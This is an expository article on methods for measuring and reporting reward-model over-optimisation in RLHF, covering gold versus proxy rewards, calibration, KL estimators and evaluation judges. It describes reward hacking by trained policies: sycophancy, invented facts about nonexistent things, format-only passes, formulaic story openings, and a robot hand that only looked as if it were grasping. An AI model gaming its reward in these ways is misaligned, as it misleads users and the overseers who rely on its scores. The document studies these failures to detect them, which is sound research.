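# Reporting reward-model over-optimisation experiments: curves and single summary scores

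## What an over-optimisation experiment measures

Reward-model over-optimisation is a failure in language model training in which a model keeps scoring higher on an automatic measure of quality while its answers, past some point, get worse. It arises mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for turning a raw text predictor into an assistant that people want to use. To study it, an experimenter optimises a model against the automatic measure, checks true quality in some other way, and records how the two diverge. Some papers show the whole record as a curve and others reduce it to a single number, and that choice limits what a reader can learn from the result.

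### Reward models, policies and optimisers

The automatic measure is a reward model, which is a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard way to train one. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and training then pushes the score of the preferred response above the score of the rejected one. This training uses the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that response A beats response B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the score. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by 1, and 88% when A leads by 2. Because only the difference matters, adding five to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 1.3 is meaningless until a zero point is chosen. A common choice is the average reward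 of the model being optimised, measured before optimisation begins.

The language model being optimised is called the policy, and the initial policy is the model before optimisation. Most studies use one of two methods to optimise it. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. It leaves the policy's weights unchanged, and a larger n means stronger optimisation. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that updates the weights. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the high-scoring ones more probable. It clips the size of each update so that no single batch changes the policy too much.

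The usual measure of how far the policy has moved in total is the KL divergence. Each response sampled from the optimised policy has one probability under that policy and another under the initial policy. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second. A response that has become ten times as probable contributes 2.3 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. Many training runs subtract a multiple of the KL divergence, called a KL penalty, from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats best-of-n and KL-penalised training as versions of one operation that reweights the initial policy's responses towards those with high reward, with the strength set by n or the penalty coefficient. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement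 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to recent large-scale training that omits the penalty, and adds that limiting how far the policy moves does not correct a wrong reward.

A reward model is fitted to a finite set of comparisons and only approximates what people want, so its reward will be wrong somewhere. Goodhart's law, in its popular wording, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Here the reward model is the measure, and optimisation makes it the target. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model has improved at the task it was given, but that task did not fully match what people want.

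This distinction matters in practice. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that validated nearly anything a user said, and rolled it back three days later. Part of the update's training signal came from a reward model built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In *Lecture 9* of his course on the subject, Lambert recounts that offline benchmarks had looked good and A/B testers had preferred the new version. Expert testers had said it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy.

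### The synthetic design

Studying over-optimisation properly requires a measure of true quality that is independent of the reward model being optimised. Human labellers could provide one, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ruled them out on cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the paper that most later work copies or disputes. Estimating a preference probability takes many labels, the differences of interest are small, and fitting a curve takes measurements at many points. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within two percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 2,400 comparisons for each point on the curve.

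So Gao and colleagues let a large reward model play the part of the human. The steps were these:

1. They took a 6-billion-parameter (6B) reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on instruction-following, and declared its score to be the truth. This is the gold reward.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held out 10% of the pairs for testing.
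3. On the remaining 90,000 they trained a range of smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. These are the proxies.
4. They optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy, once by best-of-n and once by PPO, with the KL penalty set to zero in the main experiments.
5. They scored the resulting responses with both models, proxy and gold.

The policy has no access to the gold reward, just as a real policy has no access to its users' considered opinions, and the proxy's only information about quality comes from the gold model's labels. The experimenter, however, can get a gold score for any response by running the gold model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses this design, with a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6B to 4B and up to 300,000 comparisons.

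A drawback of this set-up is that it defines the gold reward as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can also fail to match what people really intend, and that an experiment in which the labels define the truth cannot detect this failure. In an example from their appendix, a 12-million-parameter proxy picks the best of n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 it picks "A sponge", which has a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it picks a rambling answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it picks a pothole, which the experiment counts as a better answer than the sponge because its gold score is 0.55.

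### What usually happens, and what need not

The rewards for a single prompt, such as a riddle, form a jagged sequence. Gao and colleagues averaged rewards over many prompts and plotted them against KL divergence, which gave smooth curves. The proxy reward keeps rising, while the gold reward rises at first, peaks and then falls. Over-optimisation is the stretch after that peak. The gold reward falls more gently when the proxy reward model is larger.

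Noise in the proxy would not by itself make the gold reward fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, the gold reward still rises, on average by half as much as the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep scoring longer answers higher even where extra length no longer helps.

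The gold-reward curve can therefore take other shapes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), summarising earlier theoretical work, lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery alongside the usual hump. In its simplest example, the proxy is wrong by the same constant everywhere, so it still ranks every response correctly and best-of-n can do no systematic harm. In practice the gold reward may also stop rising. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies with a mild KL penalty and mostly saw it plateau while the proxy kept climbing above it. The shape is something the experiment has to find out, and an experimenter who assumes a hump may fit one to data that do not have it.

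### A curve or a number

One recent paper uses both ways of reporting. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning against a proxy reward. Its headline result is a summary score, a drop of 0.43 in accuracy on 320 held-out examples after training. The model got 141 examples wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. The score is easy to understand and short enough to fit in an abstract.

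The same paper also gives part of the curve, from three early checkpoints (saved states of the policy). Between steps 15 and 45, out of 476, the KL divergence rose from about 0.001 to 0.007 nats, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, and true accuracy on a smaller set of 84 examples fell from 0.50 to 0.33. That is a drop from 42 correct answers to 28, so the figures are rough. Unlike the headline result, though, they show that accuracy was already falling in the first tenth of training, when the policy had hardly changed, so stopping halfway would not have prevented the damage.

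A curve takes more work to produce than a single summary score, since every point on it needs a fresh round of gold scoring, and a dozen curves are hard to compare at a glance. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on what the report is for. Most reports are meant to establish one of four things: which reward model is better, which optimiser is better, when to stop optimising, or whether a mitigation works.

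### Four questions and the evidence each one needs

Researchers can compare reward models by holding the initial policy, the optimiser and the gold reward fixed, changing only the proxy, and measuring the gold reward of the optimised policies. Skipping the optimisation and comparing the proxies' accuracy on held-out pairs would take far less compute. Gao and colleagues found some support, which they call weak, for a similar shortcut. Proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons tended to reach similar gold rewards at n = 1,000.

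Wang and colleagues built one proxy on Qwen and one on Llama, two families of open models, and matched them at an accuracy of 0.798. They then asked the policies about studies, laws and towns that do not exist. Before optimisation, the policies made up details in 83% and 95% of cases. After training against the Qwen-based proxy, they did so in 97% to 100% of cases. The Llama-based proxy caused a bigger change, lowering the rates to 17% and 30%, but those policies also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. The paper's summary score, taken alone, would make the two reward models look interchangeable. This "capture index" is the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward does not match. For the Qwen policy it is 0.41 under one proxy and 0.43 under the other; for the Llama policy, 0.61 and 0.66.

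**Optimisers** are harder to compare because neither proxy reward nor KL divergence is a good common scale. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two ways of letting a policy move further from its start: lowering the KL penalty, or periodically resetting the reference model from which the penalty is measured. The two are equivalent according to an asymptotic argument, and they were equivalent on proxy reward, but the resets gave significantly higher true reward. KL divergence is a poor scale because PPO needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect. That leaves gold reward, compared over the whole range of optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that, at equal proxy reward, PPO starts with lower gold reward than best-of-n but later peaks higher, so a comparison at a single point could favour either.

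**When to stop** depends on where the peak lies along an axis the developer controls, such as training steps, n, or a KL budget. Neither the final score nor the height of the peak gives that location. Aouad and colleagues reduce each best-of-n sweep, with n up to 8,192, to its highest gold reward, and find that this height grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. (For their smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost as well, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992.) That result is a good guide to the benefit of more preference data. The stopping point itself comes from their theory, in which the sensible KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a hundred times as much data justifies only a few more nats. The exact stopping point matters much less when the gold reward plateaus. In one run described by Wang and colleagues,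 it peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed level, so further training wasted computation but did no measurable harm to the gold reward.

**A mitigation** needs a run with it and a run without it, under the same settings, and then a decision about which part of the run counts. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models against a language-model judge that marks each response on a list of criteria, and tried leaving out a random share of the criteria at each step. The proxy here is a judge with a checklist where Gao and colleagues had a trained reward model, but the gold score rises and falls in the same way. These are the gold scores for their 8B policy, in per cent, without the mitigation and with about half of the criteria left out:

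| Benchmark | Best score, without | Best score, with | Average of steps 400–600, without | Average of steps 400–600, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

A developer who can run gold scoring throughout training and stops when the gold score peaks gains 0.3 points on the medical benchmark and 2.3 on the science one. A developer who trains for a fixed number of steps without checking the gold score gains about 2 points on the medical benchmark and 7 on the science one. A report that printed only one pair of columns would be useful to only one of these developers.

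A mitigation may improve the final gold reward only because it slows optimisation, so the policy has not moved as far. Gao and colleagues found this with the KL penalty. In their set-up, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty acted like early stopping. Plotting gold reward against distance reveals such a case, because runs with and without the mitigation lie on the same curve. Yang and colleagues used a rougher check, comparing reward on the training task with and without the mitigation. The rewards were similar (95.7 with and 94.8 without on science), so it is unlikely that their policy had merely trained less.

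## Choosing the score that stands for true quality

Every claim about over-optimisation depends on the gold reward used to measure it. If the gold reward is wrong, it may fall without any loss of quality or rise while quality drops. Some theoretical work on imperfect rewards assumes access to the true reward function, but *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) points out that this assumption can fail in RLHF. In practice, the experimenter uses a larger reward model, an automatic correctness check, a language-model judge or human raters as a stand-in.

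### A larger reward model

An experimenter who uses a larger reward model as the gold model can score thousands of responses at every checkpoint and draw a full curve. This takes modest resources compared with human labelling, but the compute time isn't negligible. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a 7B gold model to score 2,000 responses at every 300th training step. This took about 18 hours on one GPU for each configuration and seed, on top of 35 hours for all the training.

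The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture, and a large size gap imitates that shortfall. The gap varies a lot between papers, so a report should give both sizes. Wolf and colleagues use a gold model 44 to 100 times the size of their proxies, while the largest proxy in Gao and colleagues' work is half the size of the gold model.

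The gold model's scores stand for true quality in the experiment, so readers need to know which comparisons the model was trained on and how often it agrees with human labels on held-out comparisons.

### A correctness check

For mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, a program can compare the answer with a known one or run tests on it. This check shares no training data or model family with the proxy, and fluent writing doesn't affect the result. *Better Call Reward* could therefore report its fall in accuracy as a count of right and wrong answers.

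A correctness check misses any flaw it does not test for. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a verifier that runs the visible tests on a program but ignores resource use, so a wasteful program gets full marks. A correctness check also cannot measure tone or tact, where many of the problems with reward models occur. A report should say what counts as a pass, and how often the check rejects a good answer or accepts a bad one.

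Those error rates depend on whose responses the experimenter used to measure them. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Success required a correct answer in the required format, but the check they audited tested only the format. They measured AUC, the probability that the check scores a random success above a random failure, with ties counting half. A flawless format check had an AUC of 0.922 on the policy's responses before training and 0.519 afterwards, barely above chance.

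The format check itself had not got worse. Training had raised the share of correctly formatted responses from 42% to 98%, so nearly all the remaining failures were wrong answers in the right format, which the check passes just as it passes correct answers. If a gold reward covers only part of what makes a response good, the experimenter should validate it on that part and name the policy that generated the test responses.

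### A language-model judge

A language model with a grading prompt can judge stories, advice and other open-ended responses at far lower cost than people, but different judges can give different results. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared five versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On a dialogue dataset, it measured how often each policy's responses beat the dataset's preferred ones, first according to a trained reward model and then GPT-4.

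The five methods scored within about three points of each other under the reward model (81.3% to 84.6%) but ranged from 58.0% to 74.0% under GPT-4. The paper's own method came first under both judges, but the version that penalises length came second under the reward model (83.9%) and last under GPT-4 (58.0%). Without human ratings of the same responses, we can't tell which judge ranked that version correctly.

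Judges also have blind spots that optimisation can exploit. A judge may score a stock phrase as valid reasoning, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes, and a policy can easily learn to produce stock phrases. Other failures can't be detected from the judge's input. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write short stories and rated the stories with a gold judge. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the checkpoint this judge rated highest had the same opening line. The judge compared only two stories at a time, so it could not detect how often the line recurred.

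Their paper is also a good example of disclosure. The gold judge is a 32B Qwen3 model. They fine-tuned it on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as preferred, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. They add that this figure is for stories written by people and does not establish that the judge is reliable on stories by an optimised policy. For a judge that works from a prompt alone, the report should also give the exact model version and the prompt. In either case, it should state whether the judge saw each pair in both orders, because some judges favour whichever response comes first.

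### Human raters

Human judgement is usually too expensive to use as the gold reward for a whole curve, even though it is what RLHF is meant to serve.

Human labellers can also be fooled, and sometimes choose a response that only appears to match what they want. Gao and colleagues cite an early experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. If a policy gets better only at appearing correct, a human gold reward rises along with the proxy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that preference labels may be inconsistent, and that a majority label may hide serious harm to a minority. A report should therefore give the number of raters per pair, how often they agreed, their instructions, and whether they had the time and tools to check factual claims.

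A workable compromise is to use a model to draw the curve and have people check it at two or three points. About 400 comparisons are enough to estimate a win rate to within five percentage points. The most useful comparison is between responses from the checkpoint where the gold reward peaks and responses from the end of training, because it directly tests whether people see the decline.

### Errors that the gold and the proxy share

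A plot can reveal over-optimisation only where the gold score and the proxy disagree. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) defines reward errors as cases in which the proxy and the ground truth disagree, so an error shared by both doesn't count.

Suppose the proxy and gold models both wrongly favour long answers. Between two checkpoints, the policy starts padding its answers, which lowers their true quality by 0.5. Both models add 0.8 for the extra length, so both curves rise by 0.3, and the experimenter reports an improvement.

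The synthetic design guarantees that the proxy shares some of the gold model's errors, because it learns from the gold model's labels. Using the same model family for both probably adds more shared errors. Gao and colleagues, whose reward models all use the GPT-3 architecture, give correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to real human preferences.

In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the gold judge, proxies and policies all come from the Qwen3 family. Proxies that give a verdict straight away usually produced policies with higher gold ratings than proxies that reason in writing first, but the gold judge also gives its verdict straight away. They suggest that on unfamiliar stories a fine-tuned judge may revert to the preferences of its base model, in which case part of the advantage would only reflect preferences that the gold judge and these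 proxies share. A second, larger judge, also a Qwen3 model, preferred the stories from the first group of policies in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to even to settle the matter.

They propose but did not run a test for the drift. The gold judge and its original, un-tuned version would compare the same pairs of stories, written by people, by the policy early in training, and by the policy late in training. If the two judges increasingly agree as the policy changes, the fine-tuning is having less effect on the gold judge's decisions. Even that result would not show whether the late stories are worse by human standards.

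The simplest precaution is to use a gold model from a different family and train it on different comparisons. Where that isn't possible, the experimenter can rescore a few checkpoints with a judge from another family. If the peak disappears or moves far, the original curve reflects the gold model more than the policy.

### Putting both rewards on one scale

Reward models differ in their units as well as in their zero points, so the vertical distance between a raw proxy curve and a raw gold curve means nothing. Gao and colleagues put them on one scale in three steps:

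1. They recentre every reward model by subtracting its average score on the initial policy's responses, so that all curves start at zero.
2. They scale the gold scores to unit variance. One unit of gold reward is now one standard deviation.
3. They rescale each proxy against soft labels. The proxy trained on hard labels, which treat a pair that the gold model separates by 0.1 exactly like a pair that it separates by 3. A soft label keeps the gold model's confidence, which is 52% in the first case and 95% in the second. They multiply the proxy's scores by whatever number brings its predicted probabilities closest to the soft labels on validation pairs, as measured by cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities.

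An example with two invented reward models, a proxy and a gold model, shows what happens without these steps. The proxy's score is always three times the gold score minus one. It therefore ranks every response exactly as the gold model does, so there is nothing to over-optimise.

| Average score | Initial policy | Halfway | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, raw | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Proxy, raw | 5 | 8 | 11 |
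| Gap, raw | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Gap after recentring only | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Gap after all three steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The raw curves drift apart, and recentring alone makes the gap look worse, because the curves now start together and then separate as they would under over-optimisation. Only rescaling removes this false gap. The third step gives a factor of one third, and multiplying the proxy's scores by it makes the curves coincide.

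If experimenters compute the soft labels from gold scores before dividing those scores by their standard deviation, they should also divide the proxy scores by that number. They should fit the multiplier only once, on responses from the initial policy, because refitting it at every checkpoint would hide the gap between proxy and gold scores that the experiment is meant to measure.

Gao and colleagues made these adjustments after the experiments. The adjustments cannot affect best-of-n, which depends only on the ranking. They thought the adjustments were unlikely to matter for their PPO runs, because the training algorithm adjusts for the scale of the loss. But their main runs had no KL penalty. With a penalty, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient, so a report on such a run must also give the scale of the reward during training.

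Calibration is needed for any claim about the size of the gap between the curves, and for any summary score built on that gap. It isn't needed to tell whether the gold reward falls or where it peaks, because these are the same on any scale.

### Comparing whole distributions

Wolf and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated plot of averages can still mislead. Optimisation pushes the policy towards responses with high rewards, so errors on those responses matter most, and an average over all responses dilutes them. Suppose two reward models agree on 99 responses out of 100, and the proxy gives the last one a 4, its highest score, while the gold model gives it a −1. The averages differ by only 0.05, but best-of-n over all 100 using the proxy picks the response on which the models differ by 5.

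Their alternative is to compare the full distributions of scores. They first standardise each reward model to mean zero and variance one, so that two models which differ only in zero point and unit count as identical. Then they compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how different two sets of numbers are. It relies on a similarity function, k(a, b), that is 1 when two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is:

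average k within the gold scores + average k within the proxy scores − 2 × average k between gold and proxy scores

If the two sets have the same distribution, scores are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero.

Wolf and colleagues applied this to iterated RLHF, in which the experimenter retrains the reward model on fresh comparisons from the latest policy and then optimises again. Over four rounds, the average proxy and gold rewards moved closer together. But within each round, the MMD fell at first and then rose again at high KL divergence, with the fastest rise in the first round. The averages alone did not show this remaining mismatch.

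MMD belongs alongside the reward curves but can't replace them, because it compares two sets of scores without matching them by response. If the proxy gives three responses −1, 0 and 1, and the gold model gives the same three 1, 0 and −1, the MMD is zero even though the models rank the responses in opposite orders. MMD also gives rare responses no extra weight, so the single bad response in the example above would barely affect it until the policy began producing many like it. Plotting the gold reward of the responses with the top 1% of proxy scores would show the tail more directly.

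Researchers also need to explain the standardisation in the report, because it can give a different gap from the method of Gao and colleagues on the same data. In the earlier example, the proxy's noise has the same variance as the gold reward. If optimisation raises that proxy by 2 and the gold by 1, standardising divides the proxy's rise by 1.4 and leaves a gap of 0.4. Rescaling against soft labels, as Gao and colleagues do, multiplies the rise of 2 by about 0.4, which puts the proxy slightly below the gold.

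### Judges that only compare pairs

A growing class of reward models, known as generative reward models, gives no score. These models read two responses, usually write a critique, and name the better one. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that with only two possible verdicts, a model can reach the right one through an unreliable critique. A more basic problem for curves is that a verdict such as "A is better" can't be plotted on a vertical axis, so the experimenter has to build a score from many verdicts.

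The simplest measure to plot is the win rate against a fixed set of reference responses. Nguyen and colleagues plot it against the square root of the KL divergence, as others do with gold reward. The net preference rate is similar. It is the difference between wins and losses divided by the number of comparisons, so zero means parity. Both measures are easy to read, but they flatten out near the top, so a policy that is still improving quickly can look as if it has stalled. In Bradley–Terry terms, raising the win rate from 50% to 54% takes a gain of 0.16 in score, while raising it from 92% to 96% takes 0.74. Choosing reference responses of about the same quality as the policy's own avoids this problem.

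Elo ratings, which come from chess, have no ceiling. Raychev and colleagues treat every checkpoint as a player, have the judge compare checkpoints' responses, and fit one rating per checkpoint so that the rating differences best explain the wins and losses. If checkpoints i and j have ratings R_i and R_j, the probability that i beats j is 1/(1 + 10^−((R_i − R_j)/400)). This is the Bradley–Terry model in different units. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means 91%. One player's rating is fixed at zero, and the initial policy is a sensible choice because fixing it there has the same effect as recentring.

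Elo ratings are comparable only within the same arena, meaning one judge and one set of players. A 4B policy trained against a 4B proxy peaks at 961 in one of the paper's gold arenas and at 1,488 in another. The proxy's ratings and the gold judge's ratings are also fitted separately. Ratings spread further apart when a judge's preferences are consistent than when they are erratic, so the vertical gap between the two curves may reflect only a difference in consistency. Raychev and colleagues warn that the diagonal on a plot of proxy Elo against gold Elo marks equal numbers and does not mean that the judges agree.

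Rating changes within each arena are safe to compare. In one of their runs, between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating under its own proxy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The proxy ratings imply that the later checkpoint would beat the earlier one 72% of the time, while the gold ratings imply 15%. These probabilities can be compared without putting the ratings on a common scale, and they can be checked with human raters. If the gold judge is right, raters should prefer the later stories in roughly one pair out of seven, and a hundred comparisons would be enough to tell that from an even split.

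## Measuring how far the policy has moved

An over-optimisation curve plots the gold and proxy scores against a measure of how far the policy has moved, usually the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Papers compute this divergence under different conventions, which can change its value for the same policy by a factor of several hundred.

### KL divergence for whole responses

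Written as a formula for a single prompt, the KL divergence is:

KL(policy ‖ initial) = the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of log [P(response) under the policy / P(response) under the initial policy]

The experimenter then averages over a set of prompts. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Suppose a three-token response has probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 under the policy, and 0.25, 0.8 and 0.6 under the initial policy. The log-ratios are 0.69, 0 and 0.41, which add up to 1.10 nats.

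KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. Suppose the initial policy gives two answers equally often, and the optimised policy gives one of them 99.9% of the time. KL(policy ‖ initial) is 0.69 nats, but KL(initial ‖ policy) is 2.76 nats. Work on over-optimisation uses KL(policy ‖ initial), which many papers call the reverse KL. The usual KL penalty also uses this version.

### Estimating it from samples

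The exact value is a sum over every possible response, so experimenters estimate it. For the plain estimator, k1, they sample responses from the policy and average their log-ratios. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions approaches the true value. However, a log-ratio is negative whenever the response was more probable under the initial policy, so a small sample can give a negative estimate even though the true value is never negative.

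Schulman's (2020) blog post *Approximating KL Divergence*, whose method many RLHF libraries adopted, compares k1 with two alternatives. The k1 estimator averages −log w, where w is a response's probability under the initial policy divided by its probability under the optimised policy.

- k2 averages ½(log w)². It is never negative, but it is biased.
- k3 averages w − 1 − log w. Over responses sampled from the policy, w averages exactly 1, so adding w − 1 leaves the expected value unchanged. It does offset much of the noise, because w − 1 is positive when −log w is negative. Each term is also at least zero.

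Schulman tested all three on pairs of normal distributions whose true KL is known. The table gives the bias and the standard deviation of a single sample, both relative to the true KL. The first two rows are his, and the last extends his example to 5 nats using the standard formulas for normal distributions.

| True KL (nats) | k1 bias | k1 st. dev. | k2 bias | k2 st. dev. | k3 bias | k3 st. dev. |
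|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 20 | 0.2% | 1.42 | 0 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 25% | 1.73 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.63 | 250% | 3.5 | 0 | 30 |

At a KL divergence of 0.005 nats, reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value takes about 40,000 samples with k1 and 200 with k3. At 5 nats, it takes 40 samples with k1 and nearly 90,000 with k3, because the k3 estimate depends on a very few samples where the ratio w is very large, while w is close to zero for almost every other sample.

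The same problem occurs with language models. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and measured its KL from the original on 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 applied to whole responses gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute the shortfall to numerical instability in computing w. A typical response here has a w of about 0.001, which puts k3 almost one nat below k1, and only rare responses with a huge w can bring the k3 average back up.

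The remedy is to apply k3 to each token and add up the results. A single token's probability usually changes little, so w stays near 1. The sum is still an unbiased estimate of the whole-response KL, provided that the responses come from the policy being measured (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025, *A Comedy of Estimators*). The token-level and whole-response versions behave so differently that "We used k3" is an incomplete description.

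Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator, which they call Rao–Blackwellised after a classical theorem on reducing variance. At every position in a sampled response, it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary, and sums these values. The estimate is unbiased, never negative, and never has a higher variance than k1. In the film-review test it gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11. Its variance was about half that of k1, so k1 would need roughly twice as many samples to be as precise. The estimator needs no extra runs of either model, but the code must keep or process the full next-token distributions, whereas k1 and k3 need only the sampled token's probability.

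The choice of KL estimator matters little for a late checkpoint, since even k1 was within about 2% on 512 responses. It matters more early in training, when the KL is small and k1 is mostly noise.

If a training run also uses a KL estimator in its penalty, the report should name it separately from the one used for plotting, because the penalty's estimator can change the curve itself and not just how accurately it is drawn. Shah and colleagues show that an unbiased estimate of the KL can still push training in the wrong direction. If the code adds k1 directly to the training loss, its average gradient is zero, so the penalty does not systematically pull the policy towards the initial one. Subtracting k1 from the reward gives the correct gradient. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with k1 in the penalty's gradient and 18 with their own estimator, and 76% of the models with the best trade-offs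 between reward and KL came from the second group.

### Nats per token and nats per response

Some software reports the average KL per token instead of the total per response. An average of 0.05 nats per token over 300 tokens is 15 nats per response. On an axis showing d, the square root of the KL, the same policy would appear at 0.22 using the per-token average and at 3.9 using the total.

Whole-response KL can rise while per-token KL stays constant. If a policy's responses grow from 200 to 400 tokens and its KL stays at 0.05 nats per token, its whole-response KL doubles from 10 to 20 nats. Over-optimised policies often write longer answers, so a per-token axis can understate how far the policy has moved.

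Multiplying a per-token figure by the average response length recovers the whole-response figure only if the code pooled all tokens before averaging. For example, a response of 100 tokens at 0.1 nats each and another of 500 tokens at 0.02 nats each both total 10 nats. Averaging within each response and then across responses gives 0.06 nats per token. Multiplying that by the average length of 300 tokens gives 18 nats, nearly double the true value.

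A simple inequality can show when a published KL is not the per-response figure it seems to be. For a reward between 0 and R_max, the average gain or loss relative to the initial policy can't exceed R_max × √(KL/2), where KL is measured per response, as Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) note in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. *Better Call Reward* reports KLs of 0.001 and 0.007 nats for its early checkpoints. If these were whole-response figures, the checkpoints' expected accuracies could differ by at most 8 percentage points, but the measured difference was 17. Chance may explain some of this, as the test set was small, and so might a different sampling setting for the graded answers. A per-token average would explain all of it. In that case, a policy writing 300-token answers had moved about 2 nats, and "the policy had hardly changed" would be too strong.

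### The best-of-n formula

For best-of-n, most papers skip estimation and use a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived by ranking the initial policy's responses by proxy reward, with u as the share that score below a given response. A single draw is equally likely to land at any u between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has density n × u^(n−1) at u, because the other n − 1 draws must all fall below it. The log-ratio of the two densities is therefore log n + (n − 1) log u. For the best of n, log u averages −1/n, so the log-ratio averages log n − (n − 1)/n.

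| n | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | 0.19 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 10.0 |

The formula is exact only if u is continuous, as the derivation assumes, so that no two draws are the same response. A language model has a finite set of possible responses, some of which may be likely. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is then an upper bound. Its error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. If δ is one in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 is no more than 0.002 nats. At n = 60,000, this limit is too loose to be useful for the same δ, although the formula may still be accurate.

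The error can be large when there are few plausible answers. With two equally likely answers, the true KL never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats) at any n, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues found the formula's estimate noticeably too high at n of about 20 when they asked a 9B Gemma model questions such as "What is the capital of France?" The formula suits long, open-ended responses much better than short factual ones.

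For short answers they offer an estimator that uses p, the selected response's probability under the initial policy. Let s = 1 − (1 − p)^n, the chance that this response appears at least once in n draws. The estimate is:

s × log(s/p) + (1 − s) × [log n + (n − 1) × log(1 − p) − (n − 1)/n]

When p is very small, the estimate reduces to the usual formula. When the response is almost certain to appear among the samples, the estimate becomes log(1/p), the KL divergence of a policy that always gives that answer. The estimate tracked the true value closely in the paper's numerical tests, but it can be noisy when based on one selected response, so it needs averaging over several.

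The formula can overestimate the KL but never underestimate it, so published best-of-n curves may sit too far to the right, with each reward plotted at a higher KL than the policy's true value.

### Why KL can't compare optimisers

PPO needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and correcting the best-of-n formula could only widen the difference. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two methods search. Best-of-n stays close to the initial policy, and its KL grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy produced by the previous step, and without a KL penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

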